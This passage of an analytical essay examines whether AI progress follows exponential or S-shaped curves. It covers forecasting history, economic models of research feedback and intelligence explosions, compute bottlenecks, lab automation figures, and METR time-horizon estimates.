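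Other outbreaks have been similarly hard to forecast. According to *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, analysts could have detected each turning point in Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak only five to ten days after it happened. For the Zika outbreak in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that the projected total number of cases stabilized once the data ran slightly past the turning point. A July 2020 paper cited by Sandberg and colleagues predicted that COVID-19 would infect a total of 14.12 million people worldwide. By the following year, the actual number was at least ten times as high. In *Predicting an epidemic trajectory is difficult*, Wilke and Bergstrom (2020) compare forecasting an epidemic to waking up at night in a moving vehicle without knowing its speed, destination or type.

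Knowledge from outside the data can help predict when a curve will bend. Brazilian mosquitoes become scarce from May onwards, so the Zika outbreak was likely to reach its turning point before then. When *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* fixed the turning point in advance at close to its true date, the projected total number of cases came close to the final one. For many technologies, nobody has comparable knowledge of when growth will slow.

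### Forecasts of a bend

The most admired S-curve forecast also relied on outside knowledge. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970, and it did. He took the total recoverable oil from geologists' estimates instead of from the production curve. His forecast of a world peak between 1985 and 2000 was wrong. Sandberg and colleagues collected the many later predictions of an imminent world peak and found that they had failed fairly consistently, although the data are plentiful and everyone agrees that oil is finite.

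Modis's forecasts allow a broader check, because he made several in one chapter in 2012, before anyone knew the results. The chapter also describes an earlier success, an S-curve he had fitted to data on US AIDS deaths up to 1988, when many people expected deaths to keep growing exponentially. The curve levelled off in the late 1990s at 2.3% of all deaths. Later data stayed close to it, and growth was essentially over by 1995.

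| Quantity | Modis's S-curve | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS deaths, US | Ceiling of 2.3% of all deaths | Growth over by 1995, then a decline |
| World population | At most about 10 billion | About 8.3 billion in 2026, still growing |
| Internet users, US | Ceiling of 72% | About 92% |
| Internet users outside the US and EU | 33% within ten years | About 60% by 2022 |
| Transistors per chip | At most about 25 billion | 92 billion in 2023 |
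| Crude oil production, US | Continuing decline | From 5.7 million barrels a day in 2011 to 13.2 million in 2024 |
| Economic output, US | Slowing growth from 2013 | About 2.4% a year from 2013 to 2024, after less than 2% in the previous decade |

The AIDS forecast was impressive but may have been partly luck. When Modis returned to the data ten years later, he found that the values he first used had changed by up to 80%. Effective drug combinations also became available in 1996, so nobody knows whether deaths would have stayed at the ceiling without them. The population forecast still looks reasonable, and the curve behind it covered more than half of its range.

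The other forecasts in the table all put the bend too early or the ceiling too low. Having data on too little of the curve doesn't explain these errors. On Modis's figures, American internet use had already reached its ceiling and American oil production was well past its midpoint, so a 20% margin of error should have been enough. But oil companies learned to extract oil from shale, and cheap smartphones brought billions of people online, which in Modis's terms started new S-curves. He had expected a new internet curve eventually, but only after a decade of slow growth.

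Modis says that his forecasts hold under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred during the years his data cover. A nuclear war would excuse a failed forecast, but a competitor's new product would not if competitors had launched new products before. By that standard, shale oil doesn't excuse a failed forecast either, because the oil industry had adopted new extraction methods throughout the period.

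The forecast about economic output shows why a good fit is weak evidence. Modis reports that a logistic curve fitted American output about three times as well as an exponential. But an exponential is a logistic curve with an infinite ceiling, so the logistic can never fit worse. The better fit did reflect a real slowdown, because American growth has been slower since 2000 than in the decades after the Second World War. But that didn't mean growth would keep slowing. In a 1998 study that Sandberg and colleagues quote, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known processes and found that goodness of fit alone was not an adequate guide to which process had produced them.

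Institutions have made the same kind of mistake without fitting S-curves. Scott Alexander collected examples in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. In its yearly *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency repeatedly expected growth in solar installations to level off, but installations kept growing. The world added about 50 gigawatts of solar power in 2015 and at least 450 in 2024. Part of the error is excusable because the agency's scenarios assume particular government policies and it doesn't call them forecasts, but people used them as forecasts. Alexander also cites the UN, which kept projecting that declines in birth rates would flatten out sooner than they did, and a curve that a team at Wharton fitted to AI data in early 2026.

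His list, the "Hall Of Fame", is limited as evidence because people remember forecasts that failed spectacularly. A sceptic could assemble an equally embarrassing list of people who expected trends to continue, starting with Stine's forecast of near-infinite speeds for 1982 and the catastrophic AIDS forecasts of the 1980s. Neither list would show how often such forecasts fail, because both leave out the ones that turned out roughly right. Modis's chapter is a better sample in that respect, but one person made all of its forecasts, shortly after a deep recession, while arguing for S-curves.

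### Expecting a trend to last as long as it has lasted

Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but objects that the bend doesn't have to come at the moment someone analyses the trend. He thinks the best way to predict the bend is to understand the process. For people who don't understand it, he proposes expecting a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted, a default known as Lindy's law.

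He illustrates the rule with two geysers. According to the signs beside them, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should still expect the second to erupt much sooner.

The mathematics is short. Suppose a trend has lasted a years, and the present is equally likely to fall at any point in its life. The trend will last at least s more years only if the share of its life that has already passed is no more than a/(a + s). Since that share is equally likely to be anything between zero and one, the probability is

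a/(a + s).

This equals one half when s = a. The geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago has a 6 in 7 chance of erupting within the next hour.

Alexander dates the current trend in AI to 2019 and concludes that it should last about seven more years, with a 22% chance of less than two. The 22% matches the formula, which gives 2/(7 + 2). Seven years is the median, but he also calls it the average, which is actually infinite because the formula gives so much probability to extremely long futures. The range is very wide, with a 90% chance that the trend lasts between four months and 133 years more.

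The rule is hard to check against history because any trend that has ended will appear to confirm it. Intel's clock speeds doubled about every two years from 1993 to 2004. Anyone who applied the rule in the first half of that period would have expected the trend to end too soon, and anyone who applied it in the second half would have expected it to last too long. The same is true of every trend that has ended, whatever caused or stopped it. If people apply the rule at evenly spaced dates, its predictions will therefore be too short half of the time and too long the other half, which is the result that counts as success.

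The rule assumes that people ask about a trend at random moments, but they may not. Von Foerster and his students published their doomsday equation in 1960 because population had never grown so fast. On Yakovenko's figures, the steep part of the curve began around 1700, so under the rule the chance that growth rates would stop rising within three years was about 1%. They stopped in 1963. Stine published his forecast in 1961, 58 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. The speed record for human travel has hardly moved since 1969, and under the rule the chance of it stalling that soon was 12%.

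On the other hand, the rule would have predicted the growth of solar power much better than the *World Energy Outlook* did. It would also have done better than Price, who predicted in 1963 that the number of scientific papers would stop growing exponentially. It had done so for about three centuries, and apparently still does. These four cases are famous too, so they can't show how reliable the rule is. But in the rule's two failures, the trend had become extreme enough to attract attention, and a trend may become extreme shortly before something stops it. If people worry about AI because its current trend has become extreme, the rule probably overstates how long that trend will last.

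The answer also depends on when the trend began. Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary choice. If the trend began in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the chance that it ends within two years is about 12%. If it began with the apparent speed-up in 2024, the chance is 50%. The rule is meant for someone who knows nothing about the process, but that person has no good way to choose between these dates.

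Alexander uses the rule to argue that anyone who claims AI will never reach some alarming level should either present a model of AI progress or explain why they reject the rule as a default. That is fair to ask of someone whose only argument is that all exponentials become S-curves, but the rule doesn't justify confidence that AI will reach that level either. The formula gives a 70% chance of reaching it if that takes three more years of the present trend, and a 32% chance if it takes 15.

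The rule also gives only the time until a trend changes, not the direction of the change. An exponential trend in AI could end because progress slows down or because AI begins to accelerate its own development. Deciding which is more likely requires evidence about how research works.

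## Whether research feeds back on itself strongly enough

Economists usually describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

A′ = δL^λA^φ

A is the level of technology, A′ is its rate of improvement, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one, and probably lower, because people who work on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's results. φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. They can help, as calculus helped physics, but they also leave fewer easy discoveries to make.

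If L is fixed, this is the growth equation dX/dt = gX^φ again, and technology becomes infinite at a finite date only if φ is above one. But suppose the researchers are AI systems, and doubling the level of technology doubles the number of them that the same computers can run. L is then proportional to A, and A′ is proportional to A^(λ+φ). The feedback exponent is now λ + φ, so infinity requires only that the sum exceeds one. (Kremer's population model takes the same step with people in place of computers.)

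With λ = 0.75 and φ = 0.5, for example, a fixed number of human researchers improve technology by a smaller percentage each year. If AI systems take over the research when technology is tripling every year, technology becomes infinite 3.6 years later, even though ideas are just as hard to find as they were for the human researchers.

It is difficult to measure λ and φ separately, but growth rates reveal a useful combination of them. For the growth rate A′/A to stay constant, λ times the growth rate of L must equal 1 − φ times the growth rate of A. Therefore

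r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of L) = λ/(1 − φ).

If φ is below one, r exceeds one exactly when λ + φ exceeds one. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill call r the "returns to R&D" in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). If doubling the number of researchers makes software four times as efficient, r is 2.

### Harder ideas and faster progress

The best-known evidence on φ is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, but the research effort needed to keep up that pace rose 18-fold. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by 6.8% a year. For the American economy as a whole, it halved about every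 13 years.

These figures imply that φ is below one, so a fixed number of human researchers will not produce a finite-time singularity. The chip figures are evidence for an AI takeoff, though people also cite them against one. If the number of transistors grows by 35% a year and research effort by 6.8%, r is about 5, and each doubling of transistors took only 14% more research effort than the one before. If chips could do all the work of designing and making better chips, each doubling would also double research effort, and the feedback would be far stronger than an explosion requires.

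For the whole economy, however, Bloom and his colleagues' figures put r at about 0.3, and each doubling of productivity takes eight or nine times as much research as the last. A loop with returns that low would fade even if machines did all the research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out more generally that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while further improvements take more work. The outcome depends on whether the available work grows faster than the difficulty.

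### Two kinds of growth explosion

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date. This happens if machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady percentage rate. Machines build more machines while their productivity grows exponentially, so output grows double exponentially, much as Kurzweil expected computing to.

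In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. This can happen if machines also do the research. In one example, research is proportional to the stock of machines, and better technology raises the output that pays for more machines. This explosion then requires only that φ is above zero.

Sandberg describes a more general model in which capital contributes to research with an exponent β. With a fixed population, technology reaches infinity if β + φ is above one, even if neither capital nor past ideas would be enough alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between fields of research with feedback from higher output to research budgets. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

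Economists have traditionally distrusted such results. Hakenes and Irmen took their rule against infinite knowledge in finite time from Solow, and Sandberg observes that economists often choose equations for knowledge that cannot explode. His reply to the rule is that a model can fit well until it breaks down. Similarly, r can be above one for years and then fall. At a physical limit it must be zero, because more research would bring no improvement. Solow's rule is correct about the end of the process, but it doesn't restrict r today.

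### One task that people still have to do

Full automation is a strong assumption. Suppose research consists of ten kinds of task, and every result requires all ten in equal amounts. A laboratory has 100 people, with ten on each task. AI then takes over nine of the tasks and does them instantly and for free. All 100 people move to the tenth task, and the laboratory produces ten times as many results. Improving the AI at its nine tasks would add nothing more. After the tenfold jump, progress depends on the number of people again, and infinity still requires φ to be above one.

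Aghion, Jones and Jones draw the same lesson for the whole economy, where growth depends on whatever is essential but hard to improve.

The cap is higher if researchers can partly make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the most research that is possible with unlimited AI labour as

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

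where L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. It is zero for the fixed recipe in the example, and Tadepalli's preferred value is 0.61.

| Share of tasks automated | Cap if σ = 0 | Cap if σ = 0.5 | Cap if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 370 times |
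| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 130,000 times |

A laboratory would need a lot of AI labour to get near these caps. With 90% automation and σ = 0.5, AI labour equivalent to 100 times the human staff would raise research 55-fold, and AI labour equivalent to 1,000 times the human staff would raise it 93-fold.

If automation stops at any fixed share below 100%, the jump may be enormous but is still finite. An explosion requires the human share to keep shrinking fast enough that the limit on the jump keeps rising. AI also has to become more efficient at the tasks it already does, because otherwise automation only spreads the same computers over more work. Tadepalli shows that further automation can't make up for a lack of efficiency gains, or the reverse.

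### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus searched economic statistics for signs of an approaching explosion in growth. He placed the singularity at the point where economic growth passes 20% a year. That rate is finite, but it would double output in less than four years.

In his account, the outcome again depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs. If substitution is easy, spending moves towards the part of the economy that improves fastest, and average growth rises. If it is hard, computing becomes so cheap that people spend little on it, and slower sectors hold back average growth.

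Nordhaus derived seven tests from this. For instance, productivity growth should speed up, capital should receive a rising share of national income, and computers and software should make up a growing part of that capital. The results of five tests were evidence against an approaching singularity. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that he put the singularity about a century or more away.

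These results are good evidence that computers had not set off an economic explosion by the 2010s. They are much weaker evidence about feedback in AI research, because a loop inside a few companies could run for some time before it affected national statistics. His data also predate AI systems that could do research tasks.

### Returns in AI research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI did all AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. They imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs.

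Suppose research speed doubles after two papers, which take two months to write. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, so each doubling is slower than the one before. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. The doublings keep getting faster as long as each one takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

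Several groups have estimated r by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. The table lists their results for three areas of software, as Tadepalli reports them, alongside the values implied by Bloom and his colleagues' figures.

| What improved | r | Likely range | Work for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 5.1 | – | 1.1 times |
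| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.4 times |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.7 times |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 2.3 times |
| American economy | 0.3 | – | 8.6 times |

The row for language models is the most relevant, and its whole range lies above one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works out what this would mean. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and Winter's 20 or so co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that are trying to automate this research.

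There is less evidence here than the number of estimates suggests. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* acknowledges that it draws heavily on the same earlier work as Eth and Davidson's report. Eth and Davidson also raised the published figures to between 1 and 4, because measures of efficiency miss new abilities and improvements made after training. They then lowered them to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips and future ones are assumed not to. Most of the estimates differ from 1 by less than these adjustments, so whether r ends up above or below 1 depends largely on judgment.

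A value of r below one would still allow a burst of rapid progress. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in under a year before slowing down. The sceptical essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* predicts roughly this pattern, with periods of acceleration but probably no explosion. Progress during such a period could be too fast for institutions to keep up with.

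### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Artificial researchers need computers to run experiments as well as to come up with ideas. A company might run millions of them and find that most are idle because it has too few computers for their experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds computing power for experiments to the research equation and holds it fixed. If thinking can easily replace experiments (σ above one), the condition for an explosion is still λ + φ > 1. If it can't (σ below one), the fixed supply of computing power caps research effort, and φ alone has to be above one. Whitfill and Wu consider such a high φ implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

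One estimate of σ, which measures how easily computing and labour replace each other, uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means the two replace each other easily.

But perhaps researchers learn what they need only from experiments close in size to the largest models. Those experiments became more expensive because the models grew faster than computing got cheaper. On this assumption, σ is estimated at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value that corresponds to the fixed recipe.

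The data aren't enough to show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The research institute Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, which would mean nine times as much for experiments as for training.

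Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. It is unclear whether this works for entirely new methods, since an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one.

Another problem is that some improvements help only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality, A. Better algorithms keep raising capability as long as T grows, but if T stops growing, they help only until A catches up with T. Historical estimates of r come from years in which training compute grew four- to fivefold annually, so they may partly reflect that growth.

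The largest training runs can last three months or more. Unless companies can shorten these runs, they limit how quickly one generation of models can follow another, like the slow factories in the objection to Yudkowsky's doublings. Eth and Davidson think companies would use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. This would delay an explosion rather than prevent it, provided the gains are large enough to improve the models as well.

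### How strong the feedback is now

The estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial automation is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or computing power. They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration can sustain itself only if the product exceeds one.

One quantity is r, which they set at 1 because algorithms and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. Another is the effect of better algorithms on capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single score, and find that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points. This corresponds to a value of 6.5. The last quantity, u, is the proportional rise in research productivity from one more point. The condition is

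1 × 6.5 × u > 1,

so each point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

They estimate u roughly by comparing two versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

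Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but appears to be strengthening. The 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole, because labour is only one input to research and because the figure depends on engineers' opinions of their own productivity. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had saved them time. But 9% is an average, so if most of the benefit came from the latest models, the newest points add more than the early ones.

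The conclusion also depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold, for all software improvements together. At tenfold, with the same growth in inputs, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below their estimate of 9%. But inputs may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. If algorithmic progress didn't speed up in proportion, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

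A research note for METR (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, describes the link from more capable models to faster progress in algorithms as the most uncertain. It could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The laboratories' own figures

Automation has advanced quickly at Anthropic, according to company figures reported by Chan and colleagues. AI wrote over 80% of the code that the company approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of its research and development work that AI did by itself, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day by late August, according to a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026).

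None of these figures measures research productivity. Code is only part of research, and OpenAI's spending is an input, like hiring more staff. Even if AI were arbitrarily good at its 26%, the formula for the cap would limit the gain to 1.35 times with a fixed recipe and 2.2 times with σ = 0.61 if people still had to do the other 74% without help. In practice AI also helps with the rest, so the true gain could be larger, but we can't tell how much larger from the 26% figure.

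The remaining tasks may also be the hard ones. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. If he is right, tasks of this kind may be limiting overall progress despite rapid gains elsewhere.

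Tadepalli tries to measure whether people's share is shrinking fast enough. Combining the growth of AI time horizons with the distribution of research task lengths gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the required value of one. Efficiency returns are only 1.07, because efficiency on tasks that AI can already do grew by 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms (about 2.5-fold), while research staff grew by 0.86.

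In simulations that vary all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both values exceed one in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out computing for experiments and training, so it can't be used to test for the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu were looking for. The main estimate also takes its task lengths from 96 tasks that METR chose for its tests. Real research may contain many more long projects, which would slow the decline of the human share. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, a result that doesn't depend on whether either value is above one.

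### What measurement would settle it

Efficiency growth is the most valuable thing to measure first. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing its rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Companies could measure efficiency growth by recording how much computing each new model needs to do the same research tasks equally well.

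They would also have to disclose how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. There are no public data on the share that goes to AI labour, and without them nobody can calculate how fast total research effort is growing.

To test whether computing is a bottleneck, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing for experiments. This would be cheaper with AI labour than with human labour. If teams with ten times as many AI researchers but the same computing made hardly any more progress, an explosion from software alone would be very unlikely. Companies could also ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. This would be cheaper still, but the METR trial is a reason not to rely too much on such answers.

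To find the number missing from their calculation, the companies would have to run another randomised trial, in which some teams use the newest model and others use its predecessor. The trial would have to measure improvements in algorithms instead of lines of code, and test them at several scales, because gains that appear only with ever more computing can't sustain a loop in which computing is fixed. If a model that scored one point higher raised research productivity by more than the threshold, currently estimated at 15%, the feedback would be strong enough to sustain itself for the time being. The companies would have to repeat the trial with each new model, because the value of a point seems to be rising and the easy improvements are running out.

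## What measurements of AI progress show so far

Until companies run trials like these, arguments about the shape of AI progress rest mostly on test scores, and the shape of a score curve depends on the scale used. Scores on any test marked from 0 to 100% must level off as they approach 100%. If an AI system's odds of answering a typical question correctly start at 1 to 99 and rise tenfold every year, its yearly scores will be 1%, 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. The yearly gain rises from 8 points to 41 and then falls back to 8, even though the odds rise tenfold each year throughout.

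Once the best AI systems score close to 100% on a test, the test is saturated and can't distinguish a slightly better system from a far better one. Researchers then write a harder test, on which the same systems get low scores. Charts of test results are therefore full of S-curves, and would be even if ability grew at a steady rate.

### METR's time horizon

METR, the nonprofit behind the trial with experienced programmers, instead measures how long a task an AI system can complete, because tasks have no maximum length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. METR hires skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. The set now has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each AI system attempts the tasks several times, and a program checks whether it succeeded.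 METR then fits the curve

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is 12 hours and β is about 0.6. Its curve gives a 91% chance on 15-minute tasks, 80% on 70-minute tasks and 50% on 12-hour tasks.

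The 12 hours are a measure of the task's difficulty, based on how long it would take a person new to the project. The AI usually finishes much sooner. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a person who already knows the work would often need less than 12 hours.

Until March 2026, METR's calculation contained a mistake that made every curve slightly too flat. A strong system succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve crosses 50% near or beyond the end of the data, where a flatter curve crosses later. METR (2026) reported that the correction lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20%, with Opus 4.6's falling from about 14.5 hours to 12.

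The last three rows of the next table are corrected values that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October 2026. The earlier rows predate the correction.

| AI system | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
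| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours |

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The correction changed the 131-day figure only slightly, to 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. Horizons have grown about 3.6-fold, sevenfold or 17-fold a year, depending on the starting date. If they had followed a single exponential, the three doubling times would be the same, so growth seems to have sped up. But a single switch to a faster exponential would explain this as well as continuing acceleration would, as titotal pointed out about AI 2027's curve.

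Some of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. When METR switched to its current set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The switch alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

METR fitted an exponential, a straight line and a hyperbola to data up to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better than the other two. It didn't use a logistic curve because growth showed no sign of slowing, so any estimate of the ceiling would have been a guess.

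### A midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's data on the 15 systems that METR counted as state of the art on release, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. This is the Wharton curve on Alexander's list of premature bends.

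Their data did contain a slowdown. Between September 2024 and April 2025, the best horizon rose from 22 minutes to 94, doubling about every 100 days. Over the next seven months it rose to 173 minutes, a doubling time of about 250 days. The gains in the two periods were 72 and 79 minutes, so growth was nearly linear, as it is in the middle of an S-curve.

Whether the trend here looks like a straight line or an exponential depends on how errors are counted. Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid with the smallest squared error in the horizon itself. If a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds instead of 2, the error is 0.3 minutes and its square is 0.09. If the curve misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 10%, the error is 17 minutes and its square is about 300. Being wrong by a factor of ten about GPT-2 therefore adds almost nothing to the total, and the latest few systems determine the fit.

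METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a tenfold miss counts almost 600 times as much as a 10% miss, and all six years of data affect the fit. Measuring errors in minutes suits someone who cares only about the latest systems, but logarithms are better for judging whether growth has been exponential over several years, which is the question here.

On the measure that Ge and colleagues used, their sigmoid is typically off by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because each curve was best by a different standard. They also tested every curve on the data used to fit it, because there were too few systems to set any aside for testing.

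The best systems released shortly before and after June 2025 had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on the tasks that Ge and colleagues used. Their curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point, or roughly 3 to 3.6 hours. In December 2025, before their paper appeared, METR published an estimate of 4.8 hours on those tasks for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as the last system in their data. That estimate was too uncertain to refute their curve, because its interval ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours.

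The next systems refuted the sigmoid, exceeding its ceiling about two months after publication. METR tested them on the new tasks, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage puts it at about 5 to 5.6 hours, but the interval for Claude Mythos Preview's horizon begins at 8.5 hours.

### Two technologies multiplied together

Ge and colleagues didn't rely only on that curve. They also proposed that AI progress combines two technologies, base models and the training that teaches models to reason step by step before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, was the first major product of such training. In their model,

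horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where base and reasoning each follow a sigmoid and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The technologies multiply because reasoning is of little use without a good base model. The fit put the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, base models had begun to level off when reasoning arrived and kept the total growing.

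They proved a theorem about a simpler version, in which k sigmoids have inflection points spaced evenly at α, 2α and so on up to kα:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and α at least 2.

Before time zero, all the sigmoids are still growing almost exponentially. Their growth rates add up, so the product stays within a factor of five of a multiple of e^(kx). Between the inflection points, it is roughly

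exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).

After the last one, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

In the formula for the middle period, the growth rate is k − x/α, which falls steadily. With three technologies, a doubling time of four months would lengthen to about six months after the first levelled off and about a year after the second, and growth would stop after the third. In a short stretch of noisy data, such a gradual slowdown could look like exponential growth.

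However, METR's doubling times have become shorter since 2019, and the product of sigmoids in the theorem can't reproduce that, because the growth rate of each sigmoid only falls. The theorem therefore supports the levelling off better than the acceleration before it. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can speed up for a while, because the factor in brackets is close to one and adds almost no growth while reasoning is close to zero, then rises later.

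The two-part model's forecasts almost match those of METR's original exponential until July 2026, and level off only after that. Both forecasts were too low. If horizons had doubled every 196 days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, they would have reached about five hours by April 2026, or a little over seven when raised by 55% to adjust for the new tasks. Even the adjusted figure is below the interval for Claude Mythos Preview.

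The two-part model's plateau is harder to rule out. The reasoning factor can at most double after its inflection point. If base models were near their ceiling by then, time horizons would level off at about 12 hours on the old tasks or 18 on the new ones. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is just under 18 hours.

Ge and colleagues call their model a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, which they accept is also plausible. They list the model's weaknesses, including the untested assumption that the technologies' effects multiply and the decision to consider only two technologies. They think continued growth depends on another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which can't be predicted from METR's data. Kurzweil and Modis likewise disagree about whether new technologies will take over as old ones level off, and AI progress so far provides only one example of this.

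### The test runs out of long tasks

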